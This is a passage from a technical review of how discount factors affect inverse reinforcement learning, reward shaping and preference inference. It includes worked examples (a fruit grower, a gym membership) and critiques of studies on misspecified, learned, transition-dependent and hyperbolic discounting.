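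Two features of the set-up may account for part of the gain. The linear program sets the expert's unknown movements from unvisited states to zero, and its results depend more on these movements when the discount is higher, so the gaps do more harm. For maximum entropy IRL, Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations for each horizon but kept the total number of steps the same, so a horizon of 5 had four times as many random starting points as a horizon of 20, and probably better coverage of the states. The search also left out discounts above the true one, so it could not show whether overestimating the discount ever helps.

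### The bound behind it

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a bound. Let γ₀ be the true discount, γ̂ the assumed one, N the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, |S| the number of states and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in the expert's own return is at most

(2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²) × √(log(|S||Π|/2δ)/2N) + R_max × (γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)).

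The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ̂. The second is the loss from planning with a discount that is too low, which falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. An intermediate discount may therefore be best.

The second term equals R_max × [1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ̂)], which also appears in the limit on the error for capped rewards. If H is the assumed horizon 1/(1 − γ̂) and e is the square root, then for γ₀ = 0.99 and R_max = 1 the bound is 100 − H + 2eH², which is smallest at H = 1/(4e). The loss can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when it is below 100.

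For 100 states, 100 demonstrated pairs and δ = 0.05, the bound is smallest at a horizon of about 1.3 steps, even if only one policy is possible. With about 5,500 pairs, it is smallest at a horizon of 10 steps. The bound also implies that the best horizon should only rise with more data if |Π| stays the same, but in the experiments the best horizon fell at first.

The proof compares the true reward with a nearby reward that explains the expert at γ̂. To find that nearby reward, it assumes that every shaping term for γ₀ is also a shaping term for γ̂, but in an environment that meets the rank condition, only constants are shaping terms for both. The main text also has N as a divisor under the square root, while the appendix derivation has it as a multiplier, which would make the error grow with more data. The explanation that a lower discount allows fewer policies also fails for positive discounts,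 because a designer can rewrite the reward to make the same policies optimal at any positive discount. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the effect than the theorem is.

### Planning with a known reward

The argument is better supported in the setting Xu and colleagues borrowed it from. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and others, 2015) studies an agent that knows its reward but has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. A lower discount factor can help this agent because errors in the estimated probabilities build up over the planning horizon.

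Suppose a job pays 1 per step and ends with probability 0.01 after each step. An agent that watches 50 steps has a 61% chance of never seeing the job end, and may conclude that it lasts forever. If it does, then with a discount of 0.99 it values the job at 100, about twice the true value of 50. With a discount of 0.9 it values the job at 10, 9% above the true value of 9.2.

When the reward is fixed and only the transitions are uncertain, a lower discount also reduces the number of policies that an estimation error could make look best. An agent with a discount of 0 always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the number of policies that could be optimal can only grow as the discount rises. Suppose a policy is optimal in some environment at a discount γ, and let γ′ be higher. Suppose we then change the environment so that at each step, with probability 1 − γ/γ′, the agent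 jumps to one fixed state whatever it does. At discount γ′, the jumps add the same constant to the value of every action and otherwise leave the problem unchanged, so the same policy is optimal. This argument fails in inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is not fixed.

### Why the two results are compatible

Skalse and Abate find that any error in the discount, however small, removes every guarantee, while Xu and colleagues, who measure a different kind of error, find that a wrong discount improves the outcome. Skalse and Abate compare the inferred reward with the true reward at a single discount, over the whole ranking of policies and for the worst possible pair of rewards. They assume that the observer sees the agent's policy perfectly. Xu and colleagues infer a reward at the assumed discount, plan with it at the same discount in the same environment, and check whether the resulting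 actions match the expert's, without comparing the rewards themselves.

Using the same wrong discount to infer a reward and then to plan with it cancels much of the error. Suppose a grower with a discount of 0.9 waits for ripe fruit worth 2, and an observer assumes a discount of 0.4. To explain the waiting, the observer must infer that the fruit is worth more than 2.5, say 3. A robot that plans with a value of 3 and a discount of 0.4 finds that waiting is worth 1.2, which is more than the 1 it would get by not waiting, so it waits like the grower. It therefore makes no mistake on the measure of Xu and colleagues. With unlimited data, an entropy-regularised observer can reproduce the agent's policy exactly at any assumed discount below 1, so on this measure the discount matters only because data are limited.

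The error appears when someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount from the one assumed when inferring it. Suppose frost now destroys the waiting fruit half the time, and the robot uses the inferred reward of 3 with the grower's true discount of 0.9. Waiting appears to be worth 0.9 × ½ × 3 = 1.35, so the robot waits. The grower would pick at once, because the true reward is 2 and waiting is worth only 0.9 × ½ × 2 = 0.9.

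## Can the discount be learned from behaviour along with the reward?

An observer who assumes the wrong discount can infer a badly wrong reward, so it would help to estimate the discount from the same behaviour. This is impossible with one agent and no restriction on its reward, because every discount is consistent with the behaviour under some reward.

### One agent fits every discount

Suppose the grower is an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 and a discount of 0.9, and ripe fruit is worth 2 to her. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, picking now is worth 1 and abandoning is worth 0. Entropy adds the same amount to all three. She therefore waits with probability 0.62, picks with probability 0.28 and abandons with probability 0.10. A grower with a discount of 0.4 who values ripe fruit at 4.5 has the same probabilities, because 0.4 × 4.5 is also 1.8.

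The two growers would also respond the same way to frost that destroys half the waiting fruit, since both would then value waiting at 0.9. But if the fruit took two steps to ripen, waiting would be worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 to the first grower and 0.16 × 4.5 = 0.72 to the second. The first would then be most likely to wait (probability 0.58) and the second to pick (0.47).

In the fruit problem, the nine reward values and the discount make ten unknowns. A policy fixes two numbers in each of the three states, which leaves four free. These are the three shaping potentials and the discount.

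Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to study decisions about schooling, retirement and having children. In these models, each option's reward includes a random shock that only the agent sees. Under the usual assumption about the shocks, the agent chooses with the same probabilities as an entropy-regularised agent, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two fields together.

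Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that for any choice of discount, distribution of the shocks and preferences for one reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits these data. They credit Charles Manski with observing that even a model with a discount of zero fits as well as any other. For the grower, that model has a reward of 1.8 for waiting itself and nothing for the ripe fruit.

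Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, report that researchers usually fix the discount at a plausible value such as 0.95 or assume a functional form that lets them estimate it. Both choices often lack economic justification.

### When the reward is known

An observer who knows the reward can learn something about a conventional optimal agent's discount factor from its policy. For example, if ripe fruit is worth 2 and unripe fruit 1, a grower who waits one step for the fruit to ripen must have a discount factor of at least 0.5.

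Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is your discount factor?*, give an algorithm that finds every discount at which a given policy is optimal. It relies on Smallwood's results that the discounts divide into intervals and that the optimal policies of neighbouring intervals differ in a single state. At the edge of an interval, the given policy must therefore tie with a policy that differs from it in one state. With N states and M actions, there are only N(M − 1) such policies to compare. For 100 states and 10 actions, that is 900 of the 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

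The algorithm takes each of these neighbours in turn. If the neighbour takes action b in state s where the observed policy π takes action a, the two tie when

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] = E[R(s, b, s′) + γV^π(s′)].

V^π is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so the algorithm has to find the roots of a polynomial. For the grower who waits instead of picking, the equation is 2γ = 1. The algorithm keeps the roots at which the observed policy is optimal, sorts them, tests the midpoint of each gap, and returns the gaps in which the policy is optimal. It then tests a point between the largest root and 1 to check whether the policy is Blackwell optimal.

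Excluding root-finding, the worst-case running time grows like N⁵M + N³M². The answer may consist of several separate intervals of discount factors. In the example where the best choice between a reward now and a walk switches at discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, one choice is optimal on three intervals and the other on two.

A single policy usually leaves a wide range, but the same agent in several environments leaves a narrower one. If the grower waits when ripe fruit is worth 1.5, her discount is at least 0.67. If she picks at once when it is worth 1.25, her discount is at most 0.8. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues ran this procedure on four simulated problems. In each, an agent with a discount of 0.9 faced 20 successive versions of the environment, with new rewards and transition probabilities each time:

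| States | Actions | Discounts consistent with all the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.90 |

These are good estimates, but the observer knew the exact rewards and transition probabilities and saw the agent's action in every state, and the agent was perfectly optimal in every version. One run per size is too few to tell whether larger problems give narrower ranges.

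Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also allow for imperfect agents by searching for discounts at which the policy earns at least a share 1 − ε of the optimal value. An observer who uses this test needs to know the true zero point of the reward as well as how it ranks policies. For example, a grower who picks at once gets within 10% of the optimum at any discount up to 0.56. Adding 1 to every reward forever does not change her choices, but it raises the value of both plans by the same large amount, so picking at once is now within 10% of the optimum at every discount. The observer could then learn nothing about her discount from her behaviour.

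### Several agents with the same reward

An observer who knows two agents' different discounts can recover their shared reward up to a constant if the environment meets the rank condition. If the discounts are unknown, two agents are not enough. The observer can find γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ and v₁ − v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the agents' value functions, from the policies alone. The observer needs the discounts only to separate v₁ from v₂, and any two different discounts give a reward that explains both agents exactly.

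Comparing a third agent with the first gives another formula for v₁, and the two formulas must agree. Under the rank condition, they agree only at the true discounts, unless some weighted sum of the three true value functions is constant across states. Three agents with different discounts therefore generally reveal all three discounts and the reward up to a constant.

If the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, two agents with the same reward are generally enough to identify both the reward and their discounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* adds (γ* − γ)V to the reward, where V is the agent's value function, to keep the agent's behaviour the same when its true discount γ* is replaced by an assumed discount γ. Under the rank condition, the result is the only state-based reward, up to a constant, that explains the behaviour at γ. A second agent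 has a different value function, so the same formula gives a different reward unless both assumed discounts are correct.

These arguments assume that the policies are known exactly. When the policies are estimated, agents with similar discounts again reveal little. For example, three very patient agents with discounts of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 would provide poor evidence.

#### Searching for the discounts

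The multiple-horizons study gives an algorithm for each kind of agent. In both, an outer search proposes a set of discounts, one per expert, and an inner step looks for a reward to match. The outer search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new proposal based on the results of earlier ones.

For conventional optimal experts, the inner step is a linear program that requires every expert's policy to be optimal at its proposed discount. It maximises the smallest advantage of an expert's action over the alternatives in states where the experts can be told apart. A simpler objective, the sum of the advantages, gave incorrect discounts of 0, 1 and 1 in a test with three experts. These are incorrect because no reward can make two experts with the same discount differ in the required way.

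For entropy-regularised experts, the inner step searches for a reward whose policies visit states as often as the experts do. An alternative is to choose the reward and discounts that make the observed actions most likely. The study proves that this can fail with the likelihood commonly used in IRL, which weights the action at step t by γᵗ. Changing γ also changes these weights, so it can raise the likelihood even when the policies already match the experts'. A likelihood that weights every action equally would avoid this problem, since with unlimited data no policy gives a higher likelihood than the true one.

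According to Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues, an earlier method by Giwa and Lee (2021) fits the reward and the discounts together by gradient steps on a likelihood, but finds only a local optimum.

#### How well the search works

The study used three test problems with three experts each. In the toy problem, an agent at the start can go directly to a final state worth 10, or get there through one of two middle states worth 6 and 7. The more valuable detour fails more often, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was. The best choice changes at discounts of about 0.43 and 0.88. The other two problems are grids. In one, the agent chooses between a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and in the other it risks falling off a cliff to reach a reward.

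In all three problems, a search over all discounts in steps of 0.01 found a reward that fitted all three entropy-regularised experts only at their true discounts. With only two experts in the toy problem, some reward fitted both experts at every pair of different discounts. When these rewards were used in new environments with random transition probabilities and discounts, about 40% of them led to policies that lost more than half the achievable return.

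The three-expert result is weaker evidence for the toy problem than for the grids. The toy agent has a real choice only at the start, so the problem fails the rank condition. If the final state leads back to itself, as the study's rank calculation implies, an observer can raise the reward for the start state slightly and adjust each agent's discount to compensate. For example, if an agent's value at the start is 2 below its value in the final state, raising the start's reward by 0.1 and its discount by 0.05 leaves its choices unchanged. This works for any number of agents. A search that requires an exact fit at multiples of 0.01 will almost always miss these combinations of rewards and discounts.

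The algorithm's own output fits this account. In the toy problem it got the reward for the start state wrong, and the discounts it found were all too high:

| Problem | True discounts | Learned discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Near or far reward | 0, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(Elsewhere, the study gives the lowest true discount in the middle row as 0.1.) The order is right in every row, but some of the values are far off. The algorithm accepts an approximate match between learned and observed behaviour, and quite different discounts can produce an approximate match even when only one set produces an exact one.

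The learned rewards were better than the learned discounts. In new environments, policies trained on the learned rewards lost an average of at most 4% of the achievable return, except in the toy problem with entropy-regularised experts, where they lost 21%. The linear program recovered the order of the discounts but not always their values. In the toy problem, it gave the middle expert a discount of 0.35, although that expert's policy is optimal only between 0.43 and 0.88.

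### Restricting the reward

Economists often have only one kind of agent to observe, so they look for assumptions about the reward instead. One such assumption, called an exclusion restriction, is that some variable changes the agent's future prospects without changing its immediate reward. An agent whose choice responds to that variable must care about the future, and the size of the response indicates how much.

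Suppose the grower decides each week whether to keep or sell a seedling. Selling ends the decision problem and brings the same reward in every state, which we set to 0. Some seedlings will be strong next week and others weak. The exclusion restriction is that keeping either kind costs her the same this week. With λ = 1, the probability of selling in a state with value V is exp(−V), so V = −log(probability of selling). If she sells strong plants a quarter of the time and weak ones half the time, their values are log 4 and log 2.

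This week, the log odds that she keeps a seedling are γ log 4 − c if it will be strong and γ log 2 − c if it will be weak, where c is the unknown cost of keeping it. Subtracting the second from the first removes c and leaves γ log 2, so the ratio of the odds is 2^γ. If she keeps 60% of the seedlings that will be strong and 44.6% of those that will be weak, the odds are 1.5 and 0.805. Their ratio is 1.86, so the discount factor γ is about 0.90.

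The restriction can also be tested against the data. A grower who ignores the future would treat the two kinds alike, so the ratio would be 1. For any discount below 1, the ratio must be less than 2, so a ratio of 2.5 would mean that some assumption is wrong.

The estimated discount is sensitive to small errors in the observed behaviour, however. If the grower's true rate of keeping promising seedlings were 58% instead of 60%, the discount would be 0.78. With 600 decisions, the standard error of the observed rate is about 2 percentage points, so an observer would need many more decisions to estimate the discount precisely. The estimate also depends on the assumption about selling. If a strong plant sells for 0.5 more than a weak one, the same behaviour implies a discount of 0.52.

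Magnac and Thesmar introduced a different exclusion restriction, on what they call an action's current value. This is the difference in value between taking that action, then the reference action, then acting optimally, and taking the reference action twice before acting optimally. They assume that an action has the same current value in two states. The discount then follows from a linear equation, provided the two states differ in their future prospects. But the current value includes rewards from later steps, so it is hard to say when the assumption should hold. Abbring and Daljord point out that applied researchers often cite the result as if it concerned immediate rewards.

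Abbring and Daljord show that restricting the immediate reward, as in the seedling example, does not always determine a single discount, because the equation for the discount is generally nonlinear. In an example with three states and two actions, discounts of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same data, while Magnac and Thesmar's restriction would give 0.31. More than one discount can fit because the difference in future prospects itself depends on the discount, so an impatient agent facing a large difference can respond as strongly as a patient one facing a small difference.

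Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition, only finitely many discounts below any fixed limit short of 1 fit the behaviour. The number is at most ρ if the agent's first choice no longer affects its state after it has then taken the reference action ρ times in a row. Selling the seedling immediately removes the effect of earlier choices, so ρ is 1 and the discount is unique. The same holds in a model of a manager deciding when to replace bus engines, because a new engine resets the mileage to zero. The restriction there would be that running a bus costs the same at two different mileages, which they consider questionable.

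A more plausible case comes from American drug insurance. In one dataset, patients paid 25% of additional costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then the full price up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future would cut back only after reaching the threshold, while one who looks ahead would start cutting back shortly before reaching it. The restriction is that a given drug brings the same immediate benefit at two spending levels below the threshold.

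Several restrictions together can narrow the range of possible discounts, since the true discount must satisfy them all. Another option is to assume that the reward has a known form with a few unknown parameters. Abbring and Daljord credit Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) with proving that this assumption can determine the discount without any exclusion restriction.

All these results assume that the distribution of the random shocks is known, just as the IRL results assume that the agent is entropy-regularised. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that an observer who assumes almost nothing about this distribution cannot rule out any discount between 0 and 1, even when the reward has a known parametric form.

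## What changes when discounting does not follow a single constant rate?

With a constant discount, every step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Some tasks need a discount that varies by step, for example because finishing the task cuts off all later reward. Potential shaping handles this with a small change to its formula. People seem to care much more about a day's delay that starts now than one that starts in a month. Ordinary shaping fails for agents that discount this way, because their preferences can change while they carry out a plan.

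### A discount for each transition

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the constant γ with a function γ(s, a, s′) that gives each transition its own discount from 0 to 1. Let D_t be the product of the discounts of the first t steps, with D₀ = 1. If R_t is the reward at step t, the return is

G = R₀ + D₁R₁ + D₂R₂ + …

The matching shaping term is

γ(s, a, s′)Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

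Multiplying the term for step t by D_t gives D_(t+1)Φ(s_(t+1)) − D_tΦ(s_t). The intermediate potentials cancel as before, so T steps add up to

D_T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If D_T shrinks to zero whatever the agent does, every return from a given start changes by −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The number of dimensions is also the same as with a constant rate, because the expected discounted visits still satisfy one equation per state.

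Adding a constant c to every reward can now change how policies rank. It adds c(1 + D₁ + D₂ + …) to the return, and an agent that can influence its discounts can influence this sum.

### Ending an episode with a discount of zero

White illustrates termination with a chain of three states, where each step gives a reward of -1 and moving right from the last state finishes the task and returns the agent to the start. A discount of 0 on that one transition cuts off all later reward, so the model needs no extra terminal state. The discount has to depend on the whole transition, not just the state reached, because if every arrival at the start had a discount of 0, moving left from the middle state would also end the episode.

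With a discount of 0, the shaping term on the final step is −Φ(s), whatever the potential of the next state. The rule that terminal states must have zero potential therefore follows from the general formula. A program that breaks the rule uses different discounts in the shaping term and the return on the final transition. In the fruit example with a potential of 10 at Done, the shaping term used 0.9 and the return used 0, which left a residual of (0.9 − 0) × 10 = 9, the bonus that made the grower pick too early.

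Discounts between 0 and 1 are useful when a task has stages. White's simulated taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. It receives a reward of −1 per step and an extra penalty for turns, which doubles while the passenger is aboard. Three versions of the task used these same rewards with different discounts. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi's total reward was −7.7. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the total was −8, because the taxi ignored the turns it would need afterwards. When the discount of 0 applied every time the taxi reached the pickup platform with the passenger aboard, it kept returning to the platform and never made the delivery.

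A shaping term has to use the same varying discounts. Suppose a designer takes minus the distance to the destination as the potential and writes a constant 0.99 into the shaping term. In White's example the destination is five squares from the pickup, so the residual there is (0.99 − 0.1) × (−5), a charge of 4.45 for picking up the passenger. (There is also an axiomatic argument for variable discounts, which bears on whether the discount belongs to the objective.)

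### Preferences that reverse

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting, which uses a constant rate.

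*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. With k = 1 per day, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, which is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. The preference switches nine days before the earlier payment.

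With a constant discount factor γ, choosing between a payment of 100 and a payment of 110 one step later always means comparing 100 with 110γ, however far away the payments are. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces preference reversals, a result that Skalse and Abate trace to Strotz (1955) and to Lattimore and Hutter (2014).

### Committing, re-planning and anticipating

An agent whose preferences reverse over time has no single optimal policy. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and enjoying the results on the step after that gives 30. Instead of buying or exercising, the agent can go home for a reward of 0.

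With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the agent has a membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of policy:

- A resolute policy sticks to the preferences the agent had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive policy makes the best plan by the agent's current preferences at every step and assumes that the agent will follow it. It buys the membership and then goes home.
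- A sophisticated policy takes the best action given what the agent will actually do later. It goes home at once.

With a constant discount below 1, all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality. With other discounts, Skalse and Abate prove that each kind of policy exists whenever episodes have a maximum length. They need a condition like this because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so a hyperbolic agent could assign infinite value to an endless stream of rewards.

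A resolute policy may have to depend on the time. Suppose an agent in some state can have 2 now or 3 one step later. If it starts there, it takes the 2, since the 3 is worth only 1.5. If it plans to arrive there after two steps, the 2 is worth 2/3 and the 3 is worth 3/4, so it plans to wait for the 3.

Sophisticated policies can depend on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later preferred the later reward a step earlier, when the two were worth 1/2 and 2/3. Skalse and Abate therefore define a standard sophisticated policy, which chooses among tied actions with equal probability.

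### Ordinary shaping under hyperbolic weights

Suppose a designer adds ordinary shaping with a constant γ to the reward of an agent with k = 1. Over three steps that end in a state with zero potential, the shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + ½[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] − ⅓Φ(s₂)

= −Φ(s₀) + (γ − ½)Φ(s₁) + (γ/2 − ⅓)Φ(s₂).

The potential of s₁ cancels only if γ is 1/2, and the potential of s₂ cancels only if γ is 2/3, so no constant γ makes both cancel.

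In the gym example, give the state reached by exercising a potential of 30 and every other state a potential of 0:

| Reward function | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Full plan, valued at the start | Exercising, valued by a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| Shaped with γ = 1/2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Shaped with γ = 2/3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Shaping with 1/2 preserves the member's comparison but makes the full plan unattractive at the start, so all three kinds of agent go home immediately. Shaping with 2/3 preserves the plan's value at the start but makes the member want to exercise, so all three buy the membership and exercise.

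For a resolute agent, a designer can fix this by letting the discount in the shaping term depend on the time step. At step t the factor is (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + 1)), which for k = 1 gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If the state includes the time, this is a transition-dependent discount, so the terms telescope as before. Bahrpeyma likewise points out that when potentials change over time, the shaped problem is an MDP only if the state includes whatever the shaping depends on.

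The fix does not work for a naive agent. It always values the future as if the current step were step 0, so at a later step it needs a factor of 1/2 where its original plan needed 2/3.

### Defining shaping by its effect

Skalse and Abate avoid the problem by defining shaping through Q-functions. The naive Q-function is the expected return, judged by the agent's current preferences, from taking an action and then following the plan that looks best now. The sophisticated Q-function replaces that plan with the choices the agent will actually make later. Two rewards differ by naive potential shaping if, in each state s, their naive Q-functions differ by the same amount Φ(s) for every action. Sophisticated potential shaping is defined the same way using sophisticated Q-functions. As with ordinary shaping, the agent's choices stay the same.

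Such a shaped reward provably exists for any reward and any potential when episodes have a maximum length. It has to be computed backwards from the last step, and there is no simple formula for it like γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It also depends on the transition probabilities, whereas ordinary shaping preserves optimal policies whatever those probabilities are.

Working backwards with the same potential of 30 in the gym example, we find that the reward for enjoying must be 30 − 30 = 0, and the reward for exercising must be −1 so that a member still values exercising at −1. Under the original rewards, a naive agent at the start valued the steps after buying at −8 + 10 = 2. With the new rewards, its best plan after buying is to go home for a reward of 0, so the reward for buying must rise from −1 to 1 to keep buying worth 1 overall. A sophisticated agent always expected to go home, so its reward for buying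 stays at −1.

Two agents with the same hyperbolic discount therefore have different sets of equivalent rewards. The potential also changes the naive agent's reward for buying, a step that neither enters nor leaves the state with the potential. Ordinary shaping changes rewards only on steps that enter or leave that state.

### What an observer can infer

Skalse and Abate apply these definitions to Boltzmann-rational agents, replacing Q* with the naive or sophisticated Q-function. They prove that a Boltzmann-naive policy determines the reward up to naive potential shaping, and a Boltzmann-sophisticated policy determines it up to sophisticated potential shaping. Both results also hold only up to successor redistribution, because Q-functions average over next states. They give no exact result for resolute agents, whose policies may depend on time.

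The ambiguity is as large as with a constant discount, because the potential is still one free number per state. For a naive agent, however, the equivalent rewards no longer form a flat subspace. If the potential in the gym is x, the reward for buying must be 1 − max(0, 2 − x/12), which stays at 1 once x reaches 24.

Even an observer who knows k, knows that the agent is naive and sees its exact policy may not be able to tell what the agent would do if it could commit. The naive agent behaves identically in every state under the original rewards (−1, −16 and 30) and the rewritten ones (1, −1 and 0). But a resolute agent would exercise under the original rewards and would buy the membership and go home under the rewritten ones, where only buying has a positive reward.

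Skalse and Abate also ask whether the inferred reward can predict behaviour under another discount. Let d₁(1) and d₂(1) be the weights that discount functions d₁ and d₂ give to a reward one step away. If these weights differ, every reward has a counterpart such that both rewards produce the same policy under d₁ but different policies under d₂. This holds for all three kinds of Boltzmann agent, in every environment with a maximum episode length where some action affects the chance of reaching a non-terminal state. If d₁(1) also differs from a constant γ, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same policy under d₁ but has a different optimal policy at γ.

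In the gym example, suppose the reward for buying rises by 12 and the rewards for both actions available to a member fall by 24. The member's comparison is unaffected because both rewards fall by the same amount. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the changes also cancel for an agent deciding whether to buy, since 12 − 24/2 = 0. With a constant discount of 0.9, they add 12 − 21.6 = −9.6 to the full plan, lowering its value from 8.9 to −0.7, so an agent with that discount would now go home instead of exercising.

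This example doesn't show the problem at γ = 1/2, because that discount matches the hyperbolic weight one step ahead. The weights two steps ahead still differ (1/4 for the constant discount and 1/3 for the hyperbolic one), and Skalse and Abate prove that any difference within the possible length of an episode causes the same problem in some environment. An observer who knows a constant-discount agent's discount can infer a reward with the right optimal policy in that environment, but no constant γ guarantees this in general for a hyperbolic agent.

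Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to identify such an agent's preferences. The theorem shows that a misleading reward always exists, but an observer may have reason to rule it out if, for example, it includes an implausible penalty of 24 for walking out of a gym. The theorem also assumes that a constant-discount policy is the right target, which is debatable for a person whose preferences reverse.

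### Experiments with biased agents

Evans and colleagues tried to infer an agent's preferences, beliefs and discounting together. Their simulated agents walk around a grid of restaurants. A naive agent sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and stops there instead. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The method assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, randomness and planning style according to how well they explain the agent's path.

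In one test, the agent chose the donut shop twice and the café once, by the longer route. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model that doesn't allow preferences to reverse inferred that it preferred the donut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% chose the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error for a sample of 50, so the result is compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that the inferred preferences are correct.

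*Human irrationality* compares an observer's inferences with known rewards. The study simulated several biases in 20 random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. Treating a biased agent as merely noisy could give worse estimates than ignoring its behaviour. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noise.

One of these biases is called hyperbolic discounting, but it does not produce reversals in the dollar example. The study computes values step by step, replacing r + γV with (r + V)/(1 + kV), where r is the reward and V is the value of the next state. A single reward R that is n steps away is then worth 1/(1/R + kn). Choosing between $100 after t days and $110 after t + 1 days means comparing 1/100 + kt with 1/110 + k(t + 1), and kt cancels, so the preference does not depend on t. The study's results are therefore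 more relevant to impatience than to agents that abandon their plans.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, did simulate naive and sophisticated hyperbolic agents. They used random 14-by-14 grids with rewards in seven squares and trained a neural network to imitate how an agent turns rewards into behaviour. In one version, the network first saw 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another version it had no known rewards, so it started from simulated optimal behaviour and learned the planning style and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards, averaged over 10 runs. All the agents in it acted with some randomness:

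| Agent | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy but unbiased | Learned, with known rewards | Learned, without known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% |

The low scores in the second column come largely from ignoring randomness, since the unbiased agent has the lowest score. The third column better shows the loss from ignoring hyperbolic discounting, which is about 13 to 16 percentage points. Learning the bias more than recovered this loss when the network had tasks with known rewards. Without such tasks, it did no better than the noisy-but-unbiased assumption for naive agents and only slightly better for sophisticated ones.

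Shah and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's reward from its way of planning, because an observer can always explain the behaviour by supposing that the agent would act the same way under any reward.

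## Should the discount count as part of the specified objective?

Researchers disagree about whether the discount is part of what an agent should achieve or only helps an algorithm achieve it. "The discount" can mean either the number a designer uses to score policies or the number a learning algorithm uses in its calculations, and the two need not be equal. Distinguishing them settles some of the dispute, but it leaves open where the scoring discount should come from and whether an endless task needs one at all.

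### The discount as part of the task

The basic argument for including the discount is that a reward function alone doesn't rank policies, so someone who provides a reward function without a discount hasn't said which behaviour they want. Distances between reward functions, such as STARC, also need a discount.

Sometimes the discount also describes a fact about the world. Suppose the grower doesn't mind waiting, but frost destroys the fruit with probability 0.1 if she waits. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the same as if she had a discount of 0.9 and there were no frost. More generally, a process that stops for good with probability 1 − γ after each step gives every policy the same expected total reward as discounting by γ. Interest on money is another source of discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher object to discounting mainly in environments without such a source, where the designer has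 to make up a number.

When the grower's discount comes from frost, it is part of the environment. If she moves to a colder valley where frost destroys 60% of the waiting fruit, her rewards stay the same but the discount factor falls to 0.4. If the discount comes from impatience, it is part of her preferences and stays the same when she moves. A designer who wants to use a reward in a new environment needs to know which kind of discount came with it.

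The most common reason for discounting in endless tasks is that, without a discount, the sum of future rewards can grow to infinity. This is a reason to choose a discount factor below 1, but it doesn't favour 0.9 over 0.99.

### When the discount drops out

Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that the discount should not define the objective in continuing tasks (those with no natural end), such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre.

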